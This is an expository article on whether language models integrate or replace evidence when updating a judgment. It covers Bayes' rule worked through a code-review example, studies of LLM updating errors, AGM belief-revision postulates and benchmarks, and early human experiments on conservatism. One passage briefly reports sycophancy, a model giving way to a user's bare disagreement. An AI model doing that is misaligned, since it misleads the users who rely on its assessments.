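# Do language models integrate new evidence into a judgment or replace it?

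## Integration, replacement and the arithmetic of evidence

Belief updating is the change in a judgment when new evidence arrives. A language model faces this task when it has assessed something (a diagnosis, a forecast, a piece of code) and then receives a test result, an objection or a document that bears on it. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses "belief" for a model's expressed assessment or risk estimate, "without implying human-like mental states". The arithmetic of updating requires only these expressed judgments.

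Suppose a model has to estimate the probability that a change to a company's software is unsafe. One in five such changes is unsafe, so the model starts at 20%. Then an automated test flags the change. The test flags 60% of unsafe changes and 10% of safe ones, so the estimate rises to 60%. Next, a human reviewer reports that the new code never handles user input, which is true of a quarter of unsafe changes and half of safe ones. The estimate should now fall to 43%.

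Counting cases shows where the figures come from. Of 100 such changes, 20 are unsafe and 80 are safe. The test flags 12 of the unsafe ones and 8 of the safe ones, and 12 out of 20 is 60%. The reviewer's finding holds for 3 of those 12 and 4 of those 8, and 3 out of 7 is 43%. (This assumes that the reviewer's finding is independent of the test once we know whether a change is safe. A reviewer who had merely read the test report would add nothing.)

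### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule does the same calculation without the counting. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its opposite, so that 20% becomes 1/4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the test that is 60% over 10%, or 6. For the reviewer's finding it is 1/2. The rule then reads:

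posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A credence is a judgment expressed as a probability. The prior is the credence before the evidence, and the posterior is the credence after it. The 43% is the reference posterior, the credence that a correct update would have produced, and the model's answer is compared with it. A model that goes wrong at the last step can give several other answers, depending on what it leaves out.

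| What counts in the last judgment | Odds that the change is unsafe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, test and reviewer's finding | 1/4 × 6 × 1/2 = 3/4 | 43% |
| Base rate and reviewer's finding | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 11% |
| Reviewer's finding alone | 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 33% |
| Base rate and test | 1/4 × 6 = 3/2 | 60% |

Integration is an update that weights old and new evidence by their strength, and it gives an estimate of 43%. Replacement is an update that drops the old evidence and uses only the new. It gives 11% if the model still uses the base rate of one unsafe change in five, and 33% if it drops the base rate too. Inertia is an update that is too small because the model keeps its earlier judgment. In the extreme case, the estimate stays at about 60%.

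Three of the four answers lie below 60%, so checking only the direction of the move would miss both kinds of replacement. Models often move in the right direction by the wrong amount. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) adapted the bookbag-and-poker-chip task, a classic experiment on human updating, and showed seven open-weight models a run of coin flips. The estimates mostly moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while larger ones frequently moved toward 0 or 1 when the correct posterior was still moderate.

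Some facts should not change a judgment at all. If the model learns that the programmer wrote the change on a Tuesday, and unsafe changes are no more or less common on Tuesdays, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 60%. A drift back toward 50% would be dilution, the weakening of a judgment by irrelevant or weak additions. Zeng and Zhang ran a test of this kind on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that estimated how likely intensive-care patients were to need a ventilator within 24 hours. Neutral additions to 4,545 patient histories did not change its estimates, and redundant ones moved them by 0.74 percentage points on average.

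### The log-odds scale

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition and puts a probability of 50% at zero. In natural logarithms, the base rate of 20% is −1.39, the test adds 1.79 and the reviewer's finding subtracts 0.69. The sum is −0.29, which is 43% again.

The practical advantage is that a piece of evidence has the same size wherever the judgment starts, which is not true in percentage points. A likelihood ratio of 6 lifts 20% to 60% but lifts 95% only to 99%, so comparisons in percentage points can mislead. In Zeng and Zhang's study, strong evidence that a patient was getting worse raised the model's estimate by 45 points on average, while matched evidence of improvement lowered it by 26. But an estimate that starts low has more room to rise than to fall, so they divided each change by the room available. After this adjustment, the model still responded more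 strongly to bad news when the evidence was moderate or strong, but the difference reversed slightly for subtle evidence.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports updates in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The test in the code review is worth 7.8 decibans and the reviewer's finding −3.0. In that study, sixteen pieces of evidence moved Claude Opus 5 by 1.4 decibans toward the truth, and Qwen3 without its reasoning mode by 4.4. This measure is useful because it does not depend on where a model starts, but it does not by itself show how far either model should have moved.

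Log-odds also make it possible to say how much a model undercounts. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write an update as

final log-odds = weight × prior log-odds + evidence term

and show that Bayes' rule requires a weight of exactly 1. Anything higher counts the prior more than once, and anything lower throws part of it away. They measured the weight by giving models arithmetic problems together with an answer that a user or a software tool had supposedly proposed. Across nine models it lay between 0.20 and 0.65. Applied to the last step of the code review, those weights would give 35% to 39% in place of 43%. The source mattered as well. All nine models kept less of their prior when the proposal came as a tool's output than when it came as a user's sentence, and one of them, Gemma-4-E4B, had a weight of 0.00 for tool output. That is replacement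 in its pure form, the 33% row of the table.

A weight below 1 does more harm over several steps, because each new message discounts everything before it. With a weight of one half, which means taking the square root of the prior odds at each step, the test followed by the reviewer gives 46%, close to the right answer, but the reviewer followed by the test gives 75%. The order makes no difference under Bayes' rule, since 6 × 1/2 = 1/2 × 6. Kawada and Kellis tested their models with two messages in both orders and found that the later message weighed more, as predicted.

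The evidence term can also be too small, which is how inertia appears in the formula. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) plotted the change in a model's log-odds against the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A perfect updater has a slope of 1. Every model tested fell below that, with Llama 3.1 8B at 0.46. At that slope, the reviewer's finding would lower the probability from 60% to only 52%. I would not rely heavily on the exact number, because these were pre-trained models of at most about 15 billion parameters, without the later training that makes a chat assistant, and the slope varied with how improbable the wording of the evidence was.

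A model may both discount its earlier judgment and underuse the new evidence in the same step. A single final number is not enough to determine which error made the result inaccurate.

### When a large change is right

A large change in a judgment can be correct. If the reviewer had attached a working attack on the new code, and such an attack were 200 times as likely for an unsafe change as for a safe one, the estimated probability that the change is unsafe should rise from 60% to 99.7%. With evidence this strong, integration and replacement give nearly the same answer, so moderate evidence is better for telling them apart.

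A retracted premise can also overturn a judgment. Suppose that after the reviewer's report, someone discovers that the test ran on a different piece of code. The factor of 6 then has to be removed, which lowers the odds from 3/4 to 1/8, a probability of 11%. The same correction applies if the test turns out to flag safe and unsafe changes equally often, because its likelihood ratio is then 1. An answer of 11% is therefore correct if the test result has been invalidated, but it is a case of replacement if the result still stands. Neither the number nor the size of the drop is enough to distinguish a correct update from replacement.

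Firmness is therefore a poor goal for a model. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates messages that only assert disagreement, such as "are you sure?", from messages that supply relevant information. The code estimate should stay at 43% after a bare challenge but change after a second reviewer's finding. The paper warns that curbing sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to the user, can also curb the revisions that evidence warrants. By Zeng and Zhang's standard, which covers both cases, a model should keep a judgment that still has support, revise one that new evidence contradicts, and scale the revision to the strength of that evidence.

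### How a chat model carries a judgment forward

A person who has reached a judgment of 60% can remember it, whereas a chat model usually receives the figure again as text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation with each request. The developer can also write earlier assistant turns that Claude never produced. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless" and tells developers to append the model's previous output to the next input.

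Both companies also let developers store the conversation on the company's servers, but the earlier turns are still part of the input. OpenAI bills for all the previous input tokens in a chain of responses even when the developer sends only a reference to the last response.

The reasoning behind an answer may not be carried forward with it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude can build on its reasoning from earlier turns when the developer's code sends that reasoning back and the current model can read it. If the conversation moves to a model that can't read it, the interface drops the reasoning and the new model answers without it. In the code review, the new model could then see 60% as its own earlier answer without seeing the reasoning behind it.

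A correction also doesn't erase the information it corrects. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight models on dialogues in which a user changes a detail of a request. Both the old and the new value could be read from the models' internal activations at the places where the user had mentioned them. To test whether the old value still had an effect, they hid its mention from the rest of the computation. Hiding it lowered support for that value by an average of 14.7 log-probability units while the value was current, and by 6.3 after the user had replaced it. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one. A withdrawn test result would likewise stay in the transcript, and the model would have to exclude it when adding up the evidence each time it re-read the conversation.

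### Counting the same evidence twice

By the time the reviewer reports, the conversation contains the test result and the model's own statement that the probability is 60%. The statement rests on the test. To a reader who can see the test and the base rate, it adds nothing, and its likelihood ratio is 1. A model that treats the two as independent multiplies by 6 twice:

1/4 × 6 × 6 × 1/2 = 9/2

That is 82%, nearly double the correct figure. Even without new evidence, the same mistake turns 60% into 90% if someone asks the model for its estimate again after the test.

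Ignoring earlier answers would not solve the problem. Sometimes the test report is no longer in the conversation, perhaps because the software shortened a long transcript, and the 60% answer is the only remaining trace of it. That answer should then count in full, once. How much an earlier answer should count depends on what else is in the model's context, so a correct update needs some account of which evidence each earlier statement already includes.

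Models seem to handle exact repetition, the easiest case. When Kawada and Kellis repeated an identical tool message, the models largely discounted the repeat, though they took in a distinct second message. An earlier answer is harder to recognise as a repeat, because a figure such as "60%" doesn't resemble the test report behind it. Zeng and Zhang held the current clinical evidence fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate they supplied. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. Some dependence is reasonable in principle, because an earlier estimate may summarise a patient's history. But in Zeng and Zhang's natural sequences, showing the model its own preceding assessment increased the error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%.

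### The right amounts

In the code review, a credence of 60% is enough to calculate the next update because the likelihood ratios are known. Often they are unknown, and then two equal credences can require different updates. If every bias of an unfamiliar coin is equally likely at the outset, someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. After one more head, the first should move to 60% and the second only to 51%.

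In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. They gave nine open-weight models either a written-out record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the same tosses as counts, then added sixteen new tosses. The original tosses should have had a weight of 64 in both forms. Their weight was 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary, with no improvement from the smallest model to the largest. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, the weight was 58 to 67 in either form. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came near 64 for both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Li and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models hold an answer without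 the evidence behind it, and recover its weight from whatever text they re-read.

A new judgment should depend on both the old and the new evidence by the right amounts. One answer can't show whether it does, but varying one piece of evidence at a time can. If the test's likelihood ratio is halved from 6 to 3 and the reviewer's finding stays the same, the final estimate should drop from 43% to 27%, whereas under replacement it stays at 11% or 33%. If the test's ratio is kept at 6 and the reviewer's is halved from 1/2 to 1/4, the estimate should again be 27%, whereas under complete inertia it stays at 60%.

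## Minimal change: the logic of belief revision and its tests on models

Bayes' rule needs a prior and likelihood ratios, and a model that is checking a contract or tracing a bug usually has neither. It has the statements it has already made and a new one that conflicts with them. Belief revision theory, a branch of logic, deals with this situation. Its standard form is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026), it is still the dominant theory. The idea behind it is minimal change, the rule that a revision should give up no more than the new information requires.

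### Belief sets and the choice of what to give up

The AGM model represents a believer by a belief set, written K, which is a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. Expansion, K + φ, adds a sentence φ with all its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ φ, removes φ, along with enough other sentences that φ no longer follows from what is left. Revision, K ∗ φ, adds φ and removes whatever contradicts it. It amounts to contracting by the negation of φ and then expanding by φ, a relation that logicians call the Levi identity:

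K ∗ φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ

Take the code review again, and suppose the model has asserted three things:

- p: the automated test ran on the current version of the code
- q: the dates in the change log are correct
- u: the new code never handles user input

A colleague then points out that, according to the log, the current version is a day newer than the test. So p and q cannot both be true, and the new sentence is ¬(p ∧ q). Plain expansion would leave the model with a contradiction, from which every sentence follows. The model has to give up p or q, and logic alone does not determine which. If it gives up q, the test result stands and the change is still 43% likely to be unsafe. If it gives up p, the test was run on other code and the estimate falls to 11%. Either way, it should keep u, because the colleague's remark has nothing to do with user input.

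An entrenchment ordering ranks beliefs by how hard they are to give up. When p and q turn out to be incompatible, the model should give up the less entrenched one. If software writes the log automatically, q is probably more entrenched, so the model should give up p. If neither ranks higher, it should suspend judgment about which is false. The ordering can't rank a belief above any of its logical consequences, because anyone who gives up a consequence has to give up the belief too.

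Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision: A Critique*, describe AGM revision in a way that is easier to work with. The believer ranks possible worlds, meaning complete descriptions of how things might be, from most to least plausible, and accepts whatever is true in all of the most plausible ones. On learning φ, the believer discards the worlds in which φ is false and accepts whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds that remain. A method of revision satisfies the AGM conditions if and only if it can be represented by such a ranking.

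Because the ranking is separate from the belief set, two models can assert the same sentences and still respond differently to the colleague. This is the logical counterpart of Li and colleagues' distinction between a belief's content and its weight. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the theory requires preferences among beliefs, which the ranking supplies, but gives limited guidance on how to obtain them from users, data or experts. A test can therefore treat giving up p as worse than giving up q, or the reverse, only if the scenario makes clear whether the test report or the log has better support. Losing u is a mistake in either case.

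### The eight postulates

The AGM model lists conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision should satisfy, without prescribing one correct revision. The symbols below are slightly simplified from *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026). Cn(K) stands for everything that follows from K, ∈ for "is in" and ⊆ for "has all its sentences in".

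| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ φ = Cn(K ∗ φ) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | φ ∈ K ∗ φ | The believer accepts the new sentence |
| Inclusion | K ∗ φ ⊆ K + φ | The result contains nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the news imply together |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K ∗ φ = K + φ | If the news contradicts nothing, the believer gives up nothing |
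| Consistency | K ∗ φ is consistent if φ is | Coherent news never produces a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are equivalent, K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ | Wording makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K ∗ φ) + ψ | Learning two things at once adds nothing beyond learning φ and then adding ψ |
| Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ K ∗ φ, then (K ∗ φ) + ψ ⊆ K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) | If ψ is compatible with the first result, learning both at once loses nothing either |

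Inclusion limits what a revision may add. If the model concludes from the colleague's remark that the programmer is careless, it violates Inclusion, because its old beliefs and the remark together don't imply that. Vacuity applies only when the news is consistent with everything the believer already accepts, and it requires the believer to keep all those beliefs. Logicians often call this requirement Preservation.

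Replacement satisfies all of these conditions except Vacuity. Suppose after each message a model accepts only the message and its consequences, so that K ∗ φ = Cn(φ). The result contains φ and all its consequences, adds nothing beyond K + φ, is consistent if φ is, and does not depend on how φ is worded. Learning φ and ψ together gives the same result as learning φ and then adding ψ.

A slightly more careful model would violate none of the eight AGM postulates. It would add new information to what it already accepts when the two are compatible, and keep only the new information when they conflict. Logicians call this full-meet revision. Thielscher and Son prove that a version of it for several agents satisfies all their generalised AGM postulates, although they consider it far too drastic for practical use. In the example, a full-meet reviser could respond to the colleague's remark by discarding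 u along with p and q without violating any AGM postulate.

Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, identified this gap early. They observed that the postulates do not seem to enforce keeping as much as possible when the news contradicts K. They even proposed a ninth postulate, under which the outcome of a conflict does not depend on the old beliefs at all:

if ¬φ ∈ K and ¬φ ∈ K′, then K ∗ φ = K′ ∗ φ

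This postulate is compatible with the other eight. Freund and Lehmann defended it as the right addition within the AGM framework. They conceded that most readers would dislike it at first, and suggested that the framework itself probably caused the clash.

The eight postulates therefore guarantee minimal change only for news that is consistent with existing beliefs. In 1999 the logician Rohit Parikh proposed a condition that closes this gap and so protects u. If a person's beliefs divide into parts that share no vocabulary, news about one part must not change the others.

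### Repeated revision

Most conversations contain more than one message. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates (DP1 to DP4) for two revisions in a row, and later work added a stronger one, Independence. In the table, φ is the first message and ψ is the second.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If ψ implies φ, then (K ∗ φ) ∗ ψ = K ∗ ψ | A more specific second message makes the first redundant |
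| DP2 | If ψ implies ¬φ, then (K ∗ φ) ∗ ψ = K ∗ ψ | A second message that contradicts the first cancels it |
| DP3 | If φ ∈ K ∗ ψ, then φ ∈ (K ∗ φ) ∗ ψ | If ψ alone would have led to φ, hearing φ first does not prevent this |
| DP4 | If ¬φ ∉ K ∗ ψ, then ¬φ ∉ (K ∗ φ) ∗ ψ | If ψ alone would not have led to the denial of φ, hearing φ first does not cause it |
| Independence | If ¬φ ∉ K ∗ ψ, then φ ∈ (K ∗ φ) ∗ ψ | The first message survives unless ψ alone would have led to its denial |

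These postulates rule out full-meet revision. Suppose a model accepts u, is told p, and is then told that p is false. Under DP2, it should end up with the same beliefs as if it had received only the last message, so it should still accept u. A full-meet reviser drops u when it is told that p is false. Thielscher and Son show that their operator fails DP2 and Independence, and that the DP2 failure mirrors an older result for a single believer. A model that replaces all its beliefs with each new message satisfies DP2, because it always ends up with only the last message.

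| Condition | Replacement at every message | Replacement only on conflict (full-meet) |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | fails | passes |
| DP2 | passes | fails |
| Independence | fails | fails |
| The other seven AGM postulates, DP1, DP3 and DP4 | passes | passes |

Both forms of replacement fail Independence, which makes it the closest thing in this logic to a requirement of integration.

DP2 also has a weakness. Suppose the reviewer writes, in one message, that the new code never handles user input and contains no known bugs. The next day someone finds a known bug in it. This contradicts the message taken as a single claim, so under DP2 the model must carry on as if the reviewer had never written, and it loses the point about user input. If the reviewer had sent the two points separately, the model would have kept the first. Since chat messages often contain many claims, a model that followed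 DP2 would have to split each message into separate claims before revising.

DP2 also forced a change in the theory. Freund and Lehmann proved that no revision of belief sets can satisfy it together with the first four AGM postulates. In their proof, every believer first accepts a contradiction, which leaves them all with the same belief set, the one that contains every sentence. They then all accept a trivial truth. DP2 requires each of them to return to their original beliefs, but revising the same belief set by the same sentence must give the same result. Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 version avoids this problem by revising an epistemic state, which can include the plausibility ranking as well as the beliefs.

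Once the ranking is part of the state, a message can change the state without changing any assertion. Friedman and Halpern use this point to argue against a principle that another logician had called "beyond controversy", that learning something one already believes changes nothing. Suppose a second engineer confirms that the test ran on the current version. The model's assertions stay the same, but p now has more support, so when the colleague points out the conflict with the log, the model may have to give up q instead of p.

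### Epistemic conservatism

Minimal change assumes a default in favour of keeping old beliefs. The philosophical principle behind this assumption is epistemic conservatism, which holds that a person may keep a belief until there is a reason to give it up. Psychologists also use "conservatism" for the finding that people often revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. That finding describes behaviour, whereas the philosophical principle is about what is reasonable, and neither supports the other.

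The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the principle in *Change in View* (1986). He argued that people do not keep track of their reasons for most of what they believe. Anyone who had to drop every belief whose reasons they had forgotten would have very few beliefs left, so keeping a belief has to be the default. But he also held that someone who comes to think their reasons for a belief were bad should give it up.

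Critics such as Richard Foley and David Christensen object that holding a belief is not evidence for it. Suppose two reviewers have read the same inconclusive file, and one of them guessed at the start that the change is unsafe. Conservatism would let this reviewer keep the guess but would not let the other adopt it on the same evidence. Cases where conservatism looks right have another explanation. Someone who cannot remember why they think a colleague is on holiday can still infer that they probably heard it from a good source, which is ordinary evidence.

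Harman's argument depends on people forgetting their reasons for a belief, but a chat model often still has the reasons for its earlier answers in the transcript. When it does, the critics' argument is stronger, because the earlier answer adds no evidence beyond those reasons.

A belief set does not record which beliefs support which others. Suppose the model has asserted, based on the test, that the change is unsafe, and then gives up p. The conclusion has lost its support, but the principle of minimal change alone would let it stand, because a change can be unsafe even if the test examined the wrong version, so there is no contradiction. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979, one of the early systems that Almeida and Casals trace, addressed this problem before AGM existed. It stored the reasons for each belief so that a program could withdraw a conclusion when its premises failed.

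### Sources that may be wrong

The success postulate requires a believer to accept every new sentence. Freund and Lehmann point out that this assumes new information is more reliable than any belief it conflicts with. They add that accepting it is obviously not the right policy in every situation. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. A single experiment will probably not persuade her that weight makes no difference, although repeated ones might.

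One way to keep Success is to be stricter about what counts as the new sentence. Friedman and Halpern suggest treating an instrument's reading as the reliable observation and the state of the world as a separate question. Similarly, a model can accept with certainty that a user wrote "the test is broken" and leave open whether the test is broken. Success is then harmless, but the difficult part is determining how strongly the user's statement supports its content. A likelihood ratio would measure that support, which the postulates don't address.

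Other theories give up Success. In non-prioritized revision, the agent weighs new information against what it already believes. In *Context-Based Belief Revision*, Schwind (2025) studies one version, credibility-limited revision, in which an agent may reject new information. A model built this way could refuse a user's claim that 7 is an even number and keep its existing beliefs unchanged.

Ranking theory, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed in the 1980s, adds degrees of belief. It gives each possible world a whole-number rank, with 0 for the most plausible worlds. The firmness of a belief is the rank of the most plausible world in which it is false. In a simple version, each piece of evidence raises or lowers the firmness by a fixed amount. If the scientist holds her theory of falling objects with firmness 3 and each contrary experiment lowers it by 1, she still believes the theory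 after two experiments, suspends judgment after three and rejects it after four. These numbers add up much as log-odds do, so ranking theory comes close to Bayes' rule without requiring exact probabilities.

### Beliefs without degrees

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) points out that AGM-type theories handle only full belief, in which someone either believes a sentence or does not. This restriction can reverse the verdict on an update. In the code review, the test raised the probability that the change is unsafe to 60%, and the reviewer's finding then lowered it to 43%. A model that asserts any claim it rates above 50% should first assert that the change is unsafe and then stop asserting it. But the reviewer's finding does not contradict the assertion, since a quarter of unsafe changes also never handle user input. Vacuity therefore requires the model to keep the assertion.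 The same problem arises with a stricter threshold. If the threshold is 90%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 should lower a claim from 92% to 85%, but Vacuity would again forbid the model to withdraw it.

In another case, Bayes' rule supports Preservation over a tempting answer. *RG FormEp Session 1*, a set of notes on formal epistemology, describes someone who believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. This person learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, and no longer knows whether both are Italian or both are French, but still believes that Satie is French. The person then learns that all three are compatriots.

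Preservation requires keeping the belief that Satie is French, because the last piece of news is compatible with it. It follows that all three are French, which rules out the weaker conclusion that they may all be Italian or all be French. Probabilities lead to the same answer. If Verdi and Bizet are as likely to be both Italian as both French, only the evidence about Satie favours either option. Someone who was 90% sure that Satie was French, for reasons unconnected with the other two, should be 90% sure that all three are.

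The news in the nationality puzzle only rules possibilities out, which is what the AGM postulates describe. The reviewer's finding instead makes one possibility less likely than another without excluding either.

When a model has to act on a divided belief, degrees of belief are often the only practical option. Suppose exactly one of p and q is false and, given all the evidence, each is equally likely to be the false one. AGM then supports only the conclusion that one of them is false. With probabilities, the model can average the two estimates of the chance that the change is unsafe, 43% and 11%, to get 27%.

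### A world that changes

Revision assumes that the facts stay the same while beliefs about them change. In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon separated it from what they called update, in which the world itself has changed and the beliefs have to catch up. ("Update" has this narrow sense only here.)

Suppose a language model is told that exactly one of two software features, A and B, is on, but not which. If an engineer then checks and reports that A is on, the model should conclude that B is off. If the engineer instead switches A on, B could be on or off. The new information is "A is on" in both cases, but the first calls for revision and the second for update. Revision selects the most plausible situations in which the sentence is true. Update applies the change to each situation previously considered possible. If A was already on, B stays off, and if B was on, both are now on.

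In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern attribute much of the difference between revision and update to whether a sentence's truth can change over time. "The block is on the table" can be true now and false later, but adding "at time 0" fixes its truth value. Revision and Bayes' rule both require sentences with fixed truth values. Friedman and Halpern show that update comes very close to satisfying the AGM requirements once every sentence specifies a time.

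Update makes the strong assumption that a recent change explains any surprise. Suppose a model believes that a program saved a file, and then finds no file. An update would lead it to conclude that something has just deleted the file, but the save may have failed. In a conversation, a model has to work out whether a message reports a change in the facts or corrects an error. A traveller who replaces "Paris" with "Rome" may have changed plans, in which case "Paris" was correct until then, or may have typed "Paris" by mistake. The model needs to know which happened to say where the traveller wanted to go last week.

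### What models keep and what they drop

*AGM-Bench* tests language models directly against these postulates, using 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios of controlled complexity. The seven models tested include OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both date from January 2025 and are several generations behind the current models.

All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, meaning that they usually accepted the new information and did not contradict themselves. But they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Preservation here means that unrelated beliefs stay stable, which is closer to Parikh's condition than to Vacuity. A model that violates Inclusion draws conclusions that neither its old beliefs nor the new information supports, which would never happen under full replacement. Violating Preservation is a partial form of replacement, because the model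 loses beliefs that the new information gave it no reason to drop.

Under repeated revision, the models more often held on to information that a later message had retracted, and more often dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning-trained models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions but deteriorated faster as revisions accumulated. This is the benchmark's most useful result for judging newer models, because models have become far better at deduction since early 2025 and many of the single-step errors have probably disappeared. Better reasoning did not protect o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 against a long series of revisions, and a new test would be needed to show whether it protects their successors.

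Some decline on large problems is unavoidable. Almeida and Casals explain that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, so no practical system can always compute it for large sets of beliefs. That does not excuse errors on small problems, such as those in Dhanda's *DeltaLogic* (2026). In each episode, a model reads a short list of premises and answers a question with "true", "false" or "uncertain". Then one premise changes and the model answers again.

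The edits correspond closely to the AGM operations. Adding a premise that supports the claim requires expansion, removing one requires contraction, and adding a fact that defeats the earlier conclusion requires revision. A fourth edit adds an irrelevant fact, which should leave the answer unchanged.

| Model | Episodes | Correct before the edit | Correct after it | Kept an outdated answer | Answered "uncertain" after the edit |
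|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 35% |

Qwen3-1.7B handled every expansion correctly, which required taking in a new reason for a claim. It failed every contraction and every revision because it could not withdraw a claim that had lost its support. Qwen3-4B, more than twice the size, also failed every contraction, while Phi-4-mini got two thirds of them right. None of the Qwen models changed a correct answer because of an irrelevant fact, so they erred by keeping old judgments rather than replacing them. This stability is uninformative for the smallest Qwen model, which answered "uncertain" to everything after the edit.

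These are very small models from the first half of 2025, and each group had only 20 episodes, so a single episode changes a result by five percentage points. Dhanda also compared the probabilities of the three labels directly, so the models had no chance to reason before answering. They could see the revised premises, and a model that worked through them again would not need its first answer. The pattern is still informative because a belief set without recorded reasons would permit the same error, keeping a conclusion after its premise has been removed.

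*ReviseQA*, a 2025 workshop benchmark by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, tests longer exchanges. It removes or adds facts and rules at each turn, so a model has to reconsider its conclusion repeatedly. The models of that time had similar trouble here and often failed to stay logically consistent.

An older benchmark shows why making models more willing to change their answers is not enough. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 models on a dataset called Belief-R. The models generally struggled to revise their conclusions when a new premise called for it, and those that were good at revising often did worse when no revision was necessary. These models are now at least two years old, but any model that simply changes its answers more readily will do better on items that call for revision and worse on items that don't, unless it also gets better at telling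 the two apart.

Belief-R and AGM-Bench also use different standards, so their results can't simply be combined. Belief-R builds on a psychological finding that people suppress an inference when a further condition comes to mind. Someone who hears "if the alarm rings, Anna leaves the building" and "the alarm rings" will conclude that Anna leaves. After hearing "if the door is unlocked, Anna leaves the building", many people are no longer sure, because the door might be locked. The conclusion still follows in classical logic, and Vacuity requires the believer to keep that conclusion because the new premise contradicts nothing.

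People who drop the conclusion read the first sentence as a rule of thumb with unstated exceptions, like most rules in ordinary language. A model that revises sensibly in conversation could therefore lose points on a strictly logical test.

Logical skill complicates all of these tests, because a model may give a wrong second answer simply by reasoning badly from the new premises. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, removed this complication with multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. They measured whether a model's judgment stayed consistent when the context grew. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the same models made more logical errors.

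## How people weigh new evidence against old

Psychologists have compared people's belief updates with Bayes' rule since the early 1960s, and researchers who test language models still use their experiments. For decades, the main finding was that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but by too little. Later work found conditions in which they revise them too much. A 1980 study used regression to separate two errors that can't always be told apart from a single answer.

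### Bookbags and poker chips

The standard experiment uses two kinds of bag, one with 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and the other with 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag, draws chips one at a time, puts each one back, and asks the participant after every draw how likely the bag is to be mostly red. A red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and a blue chip 3/7, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Eight red chips and four blue ones have a combined ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so someone who started at 50% should then be at 97%.

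*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes an early experiment that Ward Edwards wrote up with Lawrence Phillips. Five students at the University of Michigan each saw 24 sequences of 20 chips. They knew the exact mix of colours in the bags and how many of the ten bags were mostly red, which set the prior probability of a mostly red bag between 30% and 70%. Their answers were consistent but far too cautious. When the correct posterior was above 99.9%, they gave estimates between 80% and 90%. When the bags were split 70–30, four of the five students gave the answers that Bayes' rule would give for bags split 56–44 or more evenly.

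Psychologists call this conservatism. Edwards found that people answered roughly as if they raised the likelihood ratio to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. In a follow-up, fifteen students started from 50%. For the five who answered in probabilities, the exponent was between 0.15 and 0.31, which would turn the 97% above into 62% to 74%. The other ten answered in odds, which have no upper limit, and their exponents ranged from 0.17 to 0.76. Reluctance to give answers near the end of the scale therefore explains part of the effect, but most of those ten students were still very conservative.

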